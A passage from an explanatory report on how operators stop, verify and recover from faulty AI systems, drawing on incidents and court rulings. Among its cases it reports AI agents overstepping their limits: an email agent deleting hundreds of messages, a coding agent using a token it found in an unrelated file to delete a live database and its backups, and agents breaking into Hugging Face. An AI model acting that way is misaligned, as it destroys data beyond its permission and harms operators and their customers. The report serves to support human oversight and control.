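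Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Press groups said this did not go far enough, and the feature made another error, in its summary of a Washington Post story. Apple then disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. It kept them for other apps, displayed in italics, so in this report's terms Apple restricted the feature rather than shutting it down.

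Apple delivered the restriction in a software update. It released a test version to developers first, and the update would reach all users "eventually", according to The Independent's *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts over inaccuracy issues*. Phones without the update would presumably have kept summarising the news. The feature was optional, so owners could switch it off themselves, but they would need to know there was a reason to.

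Apple seems to have spent most of the weeks between the complaint and the update deciding what to do. Its first response was a clearer label rather than a shutdown. A faster switch would not have shortened the time spent deciding. But once Apple had decided, delivering the shutdown through an update added a further delay that a website owner would not have faced.

An operator that puts a chatbot in a mobile app can avoid much of this delay by having the app check a setting on the operator's own server each time it opens the chatbot. Changing that setting switches the feature off for everyone who is online. Developers have to build in the check beforehand, since adding it during an incident would itself require an update. A phone without a connection still cannot receive the change. Microsoft describes the same limit for its tool that wipes company data from lost devices and those of departing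 users: an offline device keeps access to whatever it has stored.

### Stopping at once or in an orderly way

The designers of industrial machines also have to decide what happens to work in progress. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they apply to robots. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

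Killing a program resembles a category 0 stop, and it can leave work half finished. Suppose the office assistant is telling 40 people that a meeting has moved from the morning to the afternoon, and the manager kills it after the seventeenth message. The other 23 people will still come in the morning. If the assistant archives messages by copying each one and then deleting the original, a kill between the two steps leaves a spare copy, which does little harm. If it deletes the original before saving the copy, the same interruption could lose the message.

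An orderly stop, like category 1, avoids this. The assistant takes on no new work, completes or undoes its current step, records how far it got, and then loses its access. OpenClaw's Mac app does something similar when it hosts the background program itself. If the user pauses or quits, the app gives the program a chance to shut down properly and forces it to exit if it does not respond. The forced exit matters because an orderly stop relies on the software that may be at fault.

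An orderly stop also needs a limit on how much the assistant may finish. Yue's agent was clearing everything old from the inbox, so letting it complete that task would have let it delete the rest. A better rule is for the assistant to finish handling the current message and then abandon the job. With the meeting notices, some people would still not be told, but the record would show which ones.

A category 2 stop is like stopping an assistant but letting it keep its permissions. This is convenient for a short pause, for example while the manager corrects a setting. But *Stop Category*, from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, says category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode, not for stopping it in danger. The same limit makes sense for software, because a new message or a timer could restart an assistant that has been destroying mail and still has its access.

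An operator can decide in advance whether a system should stop abruptly or in an orderly way. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* similarly bases the choice of a machine's stop category on its risk assessment and functional requirements. An assistant that deletes things should probably stop abruptly, since each further step may destroy something. One that makes bookings or payments may do better with a few seconds to finish the transaction it has begun. The library's chatbot can stop either way, because half an answer about opening hours does no harm.

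### Confirming that nothing is still acting

Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how anyone will verify that an intervention has worked. A message from the control itself is weak evidence. According to OpenClaw, a Linux computer's service manager can refuse a stop request and leave the program active, in which case OpenClaw logs the failure and starts a fresh copy of its background service. Someone who gave the order and walked away would not know that the agent was running again. When the result is uncertain, OpenClaw records a failed shutdown, which is a sensible rule for people too.

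Better evidence comes from the things the system acts on. The office manager can watch the sent and deleted folders for new activity, look for messages still waiting to go out, and check the provider's usage page for further requests. Seeing no new activity in the mailbox five minutes after the order is encouraging but not conclusive if the assistant's access token lasts an hour or a scheduled job is due the next day. The manager should check again after the longest such delay has passed.

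The librarian can check that the chatbot has stopped by opening the website on a different device and looking for it on more than one page. If a contractor added the chatbot to the events page separately, the tick box might control only the copy on the home page.

### Why an untested switch decays

A switch that worked when it was installed may not work two years later. The contractor may redesign the website so that the tick box no longer controls anything, or the only person with the password may leave. In February 2026, "wait" was one of OpenClaw's six original stop words, but the current published list includes "halt" and not "wait". If that list is complete, anyone who memorised "wait" can no longer use it to stop OpenClaw.

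These faults are hidden, because nobody notices a broken off switch until they try to use it. Engineers who maintain safety equipment have a simple way to estimate the risk. Let λ (lambda) be the average rate at which hidden faults occur and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the switch is broken is zero. After a time t, it has risen to 1 − e^(−λt). If the emergency is equally likely to come at any moment between tests, the chance of finding the switch broken is the average over the whole interval:

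1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is about λT/2, because the chance of a fault rises in almost a straight line from zero to λT, and its average is half the final value.

Suppose a hidden fault occurs on average once every two years. This rate is invented, as nobody seems to have measured it for chatbots or email assistants. With yearly tests, λT is 0.5 and the exact formula gives about a 21% chance that the switch would fail in an emergency. (The approximation gives 25%, slightly too high because λT is no longer very small.) With monthly tests, the chance falls to about 2%. If nobody ever tests the switch, the chance that it is broken reaches 78% after three years.

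The calculation assumes that every test finds every fault and that someone repairs it immediately. But a librarian who only checks that the box can be ticked may miss the second copy of the chatbot on the events page. If such a test misses half of all faults, the missed faults would build up as if there were no tests. After three years, the chance that at least one had occurred would be 53%, however often the librarian ran the test. A test therefore has to include the confirmation step as well as the command.

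It also assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate and independently of emergencies, but the same change may cause both. An update that makes the chatbot give wrong answers could also move or disconnect its off switch, making the switch most likely to be broken when the library needs it. This is a good reason to test after every significant change as well as on a schedule. Rehearsing a whole incident plan takes longer, but the librarian can test the switch in a few minutes before opening by turning the chatbot off, checking the website from a phone and turning it on again.

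## How much harm is done before the system stops?

Even a switch that works perfectly prevents only the harm that would have come after someone used it. The people who asked the library's chatbot about Sunday before the first visitor complained would have gained nothing from a better tick box. An operator can compare the value of a faster switch with the value of noticing sooner by adding up the harm:

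Total harm = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop) + remaining harm + c × time off

Here r is the harm the system does per hour while it runs, and c is the cost per hour of being without it. The three times in brackets add up to the time to stop, which runs from the first harmful act to the last. Remaining harm is harm that persists or grows after the system has stopped. It should include only what the first term leaves out, so that nothing is counted twice. For example, if a visitor posts the wrong opening hours in a local Facebook group, the harm to people who read the post after the shutdown is remaining harm.

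Saving an hour on any of the three times reduces the harm by the same amount, so it makes sense to work on whichever is longest or easiest to shorten. A shutdown-only plan prepares for the last one, carrying out the stop, which is already the shortest for many systems.

### Ten days of wrong opening hours

Suppose the library's chatbot has 300 conversations a day and gives a seriously wrong answer in 2% of them. (These figures, like all the others for the library and the office, are invented.) It then misleads six people a day, or 60 if nobody notices for ten days. Noticing a week earlier would spare 42 of them, while stopping the chatbot an hour faster would spare an average of 0.25. Even an afternoon spent waiting for the website contractor to call the librarian back would barely change the total.

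The ten days depend mostly on how often people complain. If each misled visitor has the same small chance q of complaining, the chatbot will mislead an average of 1/q people, up to and including the first who complains. Ten days at six people a day corresponds to one complaint for every 60 people misled. The average number of people misled by the time of the first complaint does not depend on how busy the chatbot is. With ten times the traffic, it would mislead 60 people a day, but the first complaint would also arrive after about a day. Doubling the chance that people complain, for instance with a "report a wrong answer" link under each reply, would halve the number misled.

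Complaints also arrive late. Someone who reads on Monday that the library opens on Sundays may not discover the mistake until Sunday, and the chatbot misleads six more people each day in between.

Staff can look for errors themselves instead of waiting for a complaint. If the librarian reads 20 randomly chosen conversations every morning and recognises any serious error among them, the chance of finding one on a given day is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. On average the librarian would find the first error on the third day, about a week sooner than through a complaint. But this is a daily chore to guard against a fault that may never occur, and a small library might not keep it up for long.

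### Five messages a second

The office's email assistant can do harm much faster. Suppose it starts deleting five messages a second from a shared mailbox that holds 20,000. The number it deletes depends heavily on how the stop happens:

| How the stop happens | Time to stop | Messages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic rule blocks the assistant after 50 deletions | 10 seconds | 50 |
| The manager notices after two minutes, decides in 30 seconds and ends the process 30 seconds later | 3 minutes | 900 |
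| The manager notices and decides just as quickly, but is ten minutes' walk from the computer | 12.5 minutes | 3,750 |
| The manager notices and decides just as quickly, but only disables the assistant's account, and its access token lasts another hour | 62.5 minutes | 18,750 |
| It happens at night and nobody notices until morning | 67 minutes | 20,000 |

The second row is not far-fetched. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted and archived hundreds of messages before she could reach her computer.

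The time to carry out the stop can matter more than anything else for the office, but it hardly matters for the library. An office manager who notices within two minutes but chooses the wrong control loses almost as much mail as one who sleeps through the whole incident. The formula treats r as constant, so it doesn't fit the last row, where the mailbox is empty after 67 minutes and r falls to zero. After that, it makes no difference whether the manager arrives at six in the morning or at nine.

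The formula has other limits. It counts every misled visitor equally, although one may lose a few minutes and another a day's pay. It can add people, messages and money together only if the operator converts them into a common unit. Its terms also affect one another, because a chatbot that runs longer usually leaves more mistakes to correct afterwards. With a rough estimate of r, the formula can still usually show whether days, minutes or seconds matter.

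### Harm that comes in one burst

The formula is least useful when all the harm comes at once. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI coding agent destroyed the database while working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test area meant to be separate from the live system.

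The agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. A coding assistant working on a test system would probably look low-risk if judged by its purpose, but this one could delete every customer's reservations.

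Nobody could have noticed, decided and acted within nine seconds. A kill switch might have prevented a second deletion, but the first took only one command. An operator can enter harm this fast in the formula as a fixed amount that no switch will reduce, and can then work only on reducing the remaining harm and the losses from downtime.

Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes, but this could not undo it. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

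Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describe a 30-hour outage. Crane's post suggests instead that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

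Sources also differ on the date. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, which fits Crane's account that the incident happened on a Friday afternoon. The OECD's monitor lists it under 27 April. Crane announced that day that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to commands sent by programs. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately.

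This change would have helped PocketOS more than any faster switch. A deletion that waits 48 hours is an in-flight action that someone can still cancel, so Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough. The delay helps only if somebody notices within 48 hours. Customers will soon report a missing reservation system, but an office might take months to notice that a folder of old correspondence is gone.

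### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, a software failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital lasted long enough for people to intervene, but they spent that time looking for the cause. The software sent out share orders automatically and did not use AI, but the case is still useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, established how much Knight lost and how long the failure lasted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

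Knight had installed new code in late July, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached this server activated an old, defective function, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

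This average simplifies what happened. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss came from these positions, so some of the $460 million was probably remaining harm. But the positions grew for as long as the system ran, so a shutdown after five minutes would have left Knight with far smaller ones.

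Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the order system and described an error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The SEC does not say how much of the 45 minutes staff spent noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the system, but most of that time seems to have passed after people knew something was wrong.

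Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, so it relied on its technology team to find the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function as well. The attempted fix increased r in the formula while the system was still trading.

An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

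The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, which is roughly what Knight lost in 70 seconds.

### Twenty-two months in New York

New York City took 22 months to switch off a chatbot after reporters showed that it was giving unlawful advice. The city launched the chatbot in October 2023, as part of its MyCity project, to help business owners understand city rules. On 29 March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was saying employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

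The following week Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online. "We're identifying what the problems are, we're gonna fix them," he told reporters, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The city added a more prominent warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could.

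The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. The chatbot was still running in early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A notice on its page said that the beta test had ended.

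The stated reason for the shutdown was cost, although the errors played a part. A spokesperson said a member of the mayor's transition team had read the newsrooms' reports and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money.

Nobody seems to have counted the businesses that followed the bad advice, so r is unknown, and the city's changes probably reduced it over time. But the chatbot stayed up for 677 days after the first report. If it had misled only one business owner a day, the total would have been 677, and a faster switch would have barely changed it. It took about five months from the launch to notice the problem and more than four times as long to decide to shut the chatbot down.

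The city could have worked on the chatbot while it was offline, though Adams's position had some merit. Many of the chatbot's answers may have been useful, and it could only become more useful if people worked on it. One of his advisers compared it to early online maps, which also made mistakes at first. But the city already published the same rules on its business website, and the warning told visitors to check the chatbot's answers there, so business owners would have lost some convenience but still had the information.

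### Why people wait

Errors like these are often hard to notice, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer does not crash or display an error message, and the answer reads much like a correct one. The error may also be hard to reproduce. A lawyer who represents tenants asked New York's chatbot whether tenants could withhold rent from a landlord who did not make repairs, and it answered no. When The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, it got two very different replies.

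A librarian who checks a complaint could have the same experience. If the chatbot gives the wrong Sunday hours one time in three, a single check will miss the fault two times in three, and the librarian may conclude that the visitor misread the page. Five checks would all miss it about 13% of the time.

Shutdown can also be delayed because people who see the problem may not know whether they are allowed to act. NIST suggests waiting perhaps 15 minutes before trying the next level of management, which is reasonable for many incidents. If two managers in turn fail to answer, half an hour passes. In that time the office's assistant would delete 9,000 messages, while the library's chatbot would mislead, on average, one person for every eight such delays. The office therefore needs someone who is allowed to stop the assistant without asking anyone.

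Stopping a system also hurts its operator visibly and immediately, whereas the harm from leaving it running may be spread among strangers who never complain. Shortly before the first report on New York's chatbot, a city commissioner had praised it at a public event for serving people around the clock without putting them on hold. Switching it off would have ended that service immediately and contradicted what officials had been saying.

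The formula can help weigh this loss when nobody is sure that the system is at fault. Let p be the probability that it is. Each hour of investigation with the system running causes an expected loss of p × r, and each hour with it switched off causes a loss of c. Stopping first and investigating afterwards is therefore better whenever p is greater than c/r.

Suppose that restoring a deleted message at the office takes a minute of staff time, and that two people have to sort the mail by hand while the assistant is off. An hour of deletion then creates 300 hours of work, and an hour without the assistant creates two. The manager should therefore stop the assistant if there is at least a 1 in 150 chance that it is deleting mail it should keep. A false alarm that turned the assistant off for 40 minutes would create as much work as 16 seconds of deletion.

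For the library, the same calculation can show that switching off the faulty chatbot does more harm than leaving it on, even if the librarian is certain of the fault. Suppose a misled visitor wastes an hour on a trip, and a visitor who finds no chatbot spends two minutes looking up the answer elsewhere. The faulty chatbot then wastes six hours of people's time a day, while switching it off wastes ten. Blocking only the questions about opening hours would be better than either, provided that the errors are confined to them.

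Small changes to the assumptions, such as a wasted trip taking two hours instead of one, would reverse this result. The calculation also leaves out trust. If the library keeps the chatbot running after learning that it gives false answers, it will struggle to explain that decision to the next person who arrives to find the door locked.

People also wait because they hope for a fix. Fixing the system was the stated plan in New York, and Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to repair theirs. A repair that seems close makes a shutdown look unnecessary, and it can seem close for a long time. Engineers may also want to watch the fault, since a stopped system can be harder to diagnose. This is a fair reason to wait if r is small, but at Knight each extra minute cost about $10 million.

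Sometimes the people on duty see a warning and decide that it does not call for a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff did this in June 2026, weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a decision may be reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it becomes riskier if nobody has to review it.

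### What organisations know about their own stopping time

Most operators probably could not fill in the formula for their own systems. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

An hour would be quick enough for the library, but the office could lose 18,000 messages in that time, and Knight's failure lasted less than an hour. The answer "within 60 minutes" is therefore little help in judging whether a stop would come in time unless the respondent also knows how fast the system could do harm.

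Nobody timed a shutdown for the poll, and some of the confident respondents may never have tried one. Only 12% reported to ISACA that they had a documented and regularly tested shutdown process. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of all respondents believed they could stop a system within an hour but did not report having such a process.

In the same poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence. If an organisation in the second group insisted on finding the cause before stopping the system, the system could keep running for a long time.

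The question about halting a system also leaves out most of the time it takes to stop one. Respondents estimated how fast they could act once an incident called for it, not counting the days or months before anyone notices. If the librarian had taken part, "under a minute" would have been a correct answer, even though the chatbot misled 60 people.

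## What harm remains after the system stops?

After the librarian switches off the chatbot, the people it misled still believe the library opens on Sundays. Some have already made the trip, and others will make it next weekend. How much of this harm the library can repair depends on what records it kept before the shutdown.

| What remains | What would repair it | What the operator must have kept |
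|---|---|---|
| Advice that people have acted on or will act on | A correction that reaches them, and compensation if they lost money | Dated conversations, and a way to reach the people |
| Messages and payments sent | A second message to each recipient, or a request to return the money | The exact text, a list of recipients, payment references |
| Records altered or deleted | Restoring them from a copy | A backup that the system could not reach, and a log of its changes |
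| Private data disclosed | Nothing fully, though recipients can delete their copies and the people concerned can protect themselves | A record of which data went to whom |

The library has to deal only with advice the chatbot has already given. If the chatbot has told six people a day the wrong hours since Monday and the librarian switches it off on Wednesday evening, 18 people may still come on Sunday. There is time to warn them, but the library can't contact them directly because the chatbot never asked for their names or addresses. The best place for a correction is probably where the chatbot used to be on the website, since some of the 18 may return there.

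The librarian could use stored conversations to find out when the errors began and whether there were others. But visitors type personal things into chat windows, and the stored conversations could leak. Keeping them for a month or two would cover a ten-day fault without building up years of them.

Bad advice can keep doing harm as long as people follow it. A shopkeeper who refused cash because of New York's MyCity chatbot might still be refusing it after the city took the chatbot down.

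The office could face all four kinds of harm. If its assistant emailed 30 clients the wrong deadline, the office would have to write to all 30 again, because it usually can't recall an email that has reached another organisation. The sent folder would normally show which clients to contact, but this assistant can delete messages there too. The office could solve this by keeping a copy of outgoing mail that the assistant cannot change or delete. The assistant cannot make payments itself, but an employee might pay an invoice that it had approved by email, and the recipient might refuse to return the money.

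Restoring 900 deleted messages, at a minute each, would take 15 hours of staff time. That assumes a separate copy exists. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database and found it had no other copy. Altered records can be harder to repair than deleted ones because a wrong phone number looks much like a right one. If the office keeps backups for 30 days and notices the change after 45 days, every backup contains the error. Restoring an old copy also discards the correct changes staff have made since, so a log of the system's changes helps staff reverse those and keep their own.

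Disclosure is the hardest harm to repair. If a file goes to the wrong person, the office can ask them to delete it but cannot check that they did. Some leaked information, such as a client's medical history, also cannot be changed the way a password can.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An operator may also owe money for what its chatbot told someone. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early example.

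On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

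Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later. They applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

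Switching off the chatbot on 12 November would not have stopped Moffatt from relying on its answer again when booking the return flight on the 16th; only a correction that reached Moffatt could have done so.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

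He found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. (The decision seems to contain two $10 slips in addition, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced fare for the outbound flight. Without them the damages would have been $670.88, or $20 more.)

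The ruling depended on what Air Canada had told Moffatt in November 2022, so removing the chatbot afterwards would not have changed the result. Better records might have helped the company a little. It did not produce the contract terms it relied on or any evidence of the real bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. An operator that keeps no records of conversations may likewise have no evidence to dispute a customer's screenshot.

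### Later rulings

Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, lost a court case in Germany over false claims by its website chatbot, even though it had the chatbot switched off as soon as it received a warning letter. The chatbot had described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. According to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, a consumer association sent the letter on 10 April 2025, a week after the chatbot gave these answers. Aesthetify also had the chatbot reprogrammed and admitted the error, but it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, or to pay the association's costs of €260.

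On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and ordered the company to pay the €260. The court treated the original violation as a sign that the company might repeat it, and said that removing this risk generally requires a formal promise to stop, backed by a penalty. Shutting the chatbot down permanently would therefore probably not have been enough either.

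The court held the repair against Aesthetify, reasoning that if the company could reprogram the chatbot so easily afterwards, it had control over the answers and could have prevented them before launch. Härting, a German law firm, notes that the court treated the answers as the company's own conduct, not a third party's. According to another law firm, CMS, the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

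Two other German courts have held companies liable for false statements by their AI. A Hamburg court ruled against the operator of Grok after the chatbot falsely claimed that an association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). A Munich court held Google directly liable for false answers from its own AI, though Google could still appeal (DPA, *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*, 2026).

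In January 2026, by contrast, a Chinese court dismissed a user's claim over an AI app's error. In June 2025, the app had given the user false information about a university campus, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, asking for nearly 10,000 yuan, the news site Sixth Tone reports. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the promise did not bind the developer and that an error does not create liability without fault. Neither side appealed.

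This limits the Canadian decision less than it might seem to, because Moffatt also had to show that the company had been careless. The facts also differed, since the Chinese app answered a question about a university its operator didn't run, while Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund rules. Like Air Canada's, most website chatbots, including the library's, answer questions about the organisation that runs them.

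DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. California's 2025 law AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper suggests that the German and Canadian rulings may be part of a trend towards effectively strict liability (liability without fault). That seems too strong for the Canadian case, which rested on negligence. Rivers also based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, so it is less clear what a free public library would owe a visitor who wasted a bus fare.

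### Seventy-two hours to report a data breach

Some duties begin at about the time an operator stops the system. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it (GDPR.eu, *Art. 33 GDPR*). A report made after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay.

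Suppose the office is in the EU. At 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, the manager discovers that the assistant has emailed a list of clients' names, addresses and bank details to the wrong customer. The manager stops the assistant at 4:02, but the office still has to report the breach by 4 p.m. on Friday. By then, the manager should find out, as far as possible, what the list contained and how many clients were on it. The office can report what it knows and send the remaining details later.

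The office would probably have to report a breach that put bank details in a stranger's inbox, because the only breaches it need not report are those unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the clients is high, it must also tell them. It must document the breach whether or not it reports it, as Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) cover the accidental alteration, loss or destruction of personal data as well as leaks. If the assistant deleted 900 messages containing clients' details, the office might have to report the deletion, even if nobody outside had seen the messages. The Board treats the loss as permanent if the organisation cannot restore the data, for example from a backup.

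Sometimes the vendor notices a breach first. A company that processes personal data on the office's behalf must tell the office about a breach without undue delay. The office should give it a contact address other than the shared mailbox, because the assistant could delete a warning sent there.

The 72-hour deadline may change. The European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and focusing the duty on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text were still to come. Operators should therefore still plan for 72 hours.

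### Stopping the action and keeping the record

A hasty stop can destroy part of the record an operator needs to explain an incident. A running program keeps some of its work in memory, which the computer clears when the program ends. For an AI agent, this may include the conversation so far, the instructions that remain in it and the steps under way. To confirm that compaction had lost an instruction, as in Summer Yue's case, someone would need to compare the compressed text with the original. Some agents save the compressed text to disk, but others may hold the only copy in memory.

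Temporary logs are also easy to lose. Some hosting services discard a program's local files when it stops, and some logs overwrite their oldest entries. Deleting a chatbot's account, rather than switching the chatbot off, may erase its conversation history.

The manager can avoid this by removing the system's ability to act before ending the program. If the assistant runs on an office computer and the mailbox is online, unplugging the network cable immediately cuts that copy off from the mailbox and leaves its memory intact. The manager can then save the conversation and logs before closing the program. If the assistant runs on a rented server, the hosting company may offer a way to suspend the machine and save its memory. The manager still has to stop any copies elsewhere separately.

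If the manager has no quick way to cut the connection, killing the program immediately is better than saving the logs first. At five deletions a second, the program would delete another 600 messages during two minutes of saving logs. An operator can avoid this choice by having the program continuously write its log to a place where it cannot alter the record.

Repairs can also destroy evidence, so before correcting the chatbot, the librarian should save the wrong answer, the chatbot's instructions, the name of the model version and the web pages it used. Asking the model later why it gave the answer is a poor substitute, because its explanation is new text and may not describe the real cause.

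Under the City of San José template, staff log who collected or handled each piece of evidence, when, and where they stored it, and they sign whenever it changes hands. That is sensible if a lawsuit is likely, but for an error like a wrong opening time, a dated folder that nobody edits would probably be enough.

### Before switching it on again

Stopping a system does not change its instructions, data or model, so switching it on again without knowing the cause brings the fault back. The library's chatbot might have given Sunday hours because it found an old page that still listed them, because it invented them, or because the provider had updated the model. Deleting the old page would fix the fault only in the first case.

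A repair can also hide a fault without removing its cause. Aesthetify told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The Hamm court accepted that the chatbot could no longer make claims of the disputed kind. But the clinic said it had trained the chatbot only on its own material, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. The chatbot had apparently made up the false claims, and a filter for one word would not stop it from making up something else, such as a price.

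The next check is whether the repair works, and one correct answer is not enough to show that. If a fault appears in a fraction f of answers, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − f)^n. A chatbot that gives the wrong Sunday hours one time in three would give eight correct answers in a row only about 4% of the time. Ruling out serious errors in general is harder. If 2% of conversations contained one, the librarian would need 149 test conversations to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors, and the test questions would have to resemble those that visitors ask. A small library might reasonably test opening hours thoroughly, sample the other subjects and read the real conversations for the first week.

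The office manager also has to check what the assistant will do as soon as it restarts. It may resume an old task from its saved session or schedule. Mail will have piled up while it was off, and it might answer clients whom staff have already answered. The manager should clear the old tasks and have the assistant start with new messages only. Staff should also restore damaged records before the restart so that the assistant does not act on them.

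San José's template requires staff to test, validate and approve a system before it returns to use, and to confirm that it still meets its original objective. In a small office, one person may do all of this, but that person should at least decide whether the system should return to use. Otherwise a colleague who wants to use the assistant may switch it back on.

If nobody finds the cause, the operator can leave the system off or bring it back with restrictions on what it can do. The library could block questions about opening hours and link to the right page instead. The office could let the assistant sort mail and draft replies, but withhold permission to send or delete until it has worked without trouble for a few weeks. The fault might still return, but with those restrictions the assistant couldn't delete anything or send a client's details to a stranger.

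## Who does the work when the system is off?

While the librarian looks for the cause of the wrong opening hours, visitors keep coming to the website with questions. In the harm formula, their trouble is part of c, the cost per hour of being without the system. For the library, c is small because the right hours are on another page. The office has more to lose. Suppose the manager switches the assistant off at eleven and nobody reads the mailbox. At noon, a client writes to cancel a delivery due at three. The assistant has always answered within minutes, so the client assumes the office knows, and the delivery goes ahead. The client would probably have telephoned if the office had never used an assistant.

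### What can take the system's place

An operator can fall back on staff, fixed rules, an earlier version of the system, a second supplier, or a plain notice that the service is off. The Reserve Bank of India's draft would have banks prepare some fallback for every model, but most operators can choose for themselves.

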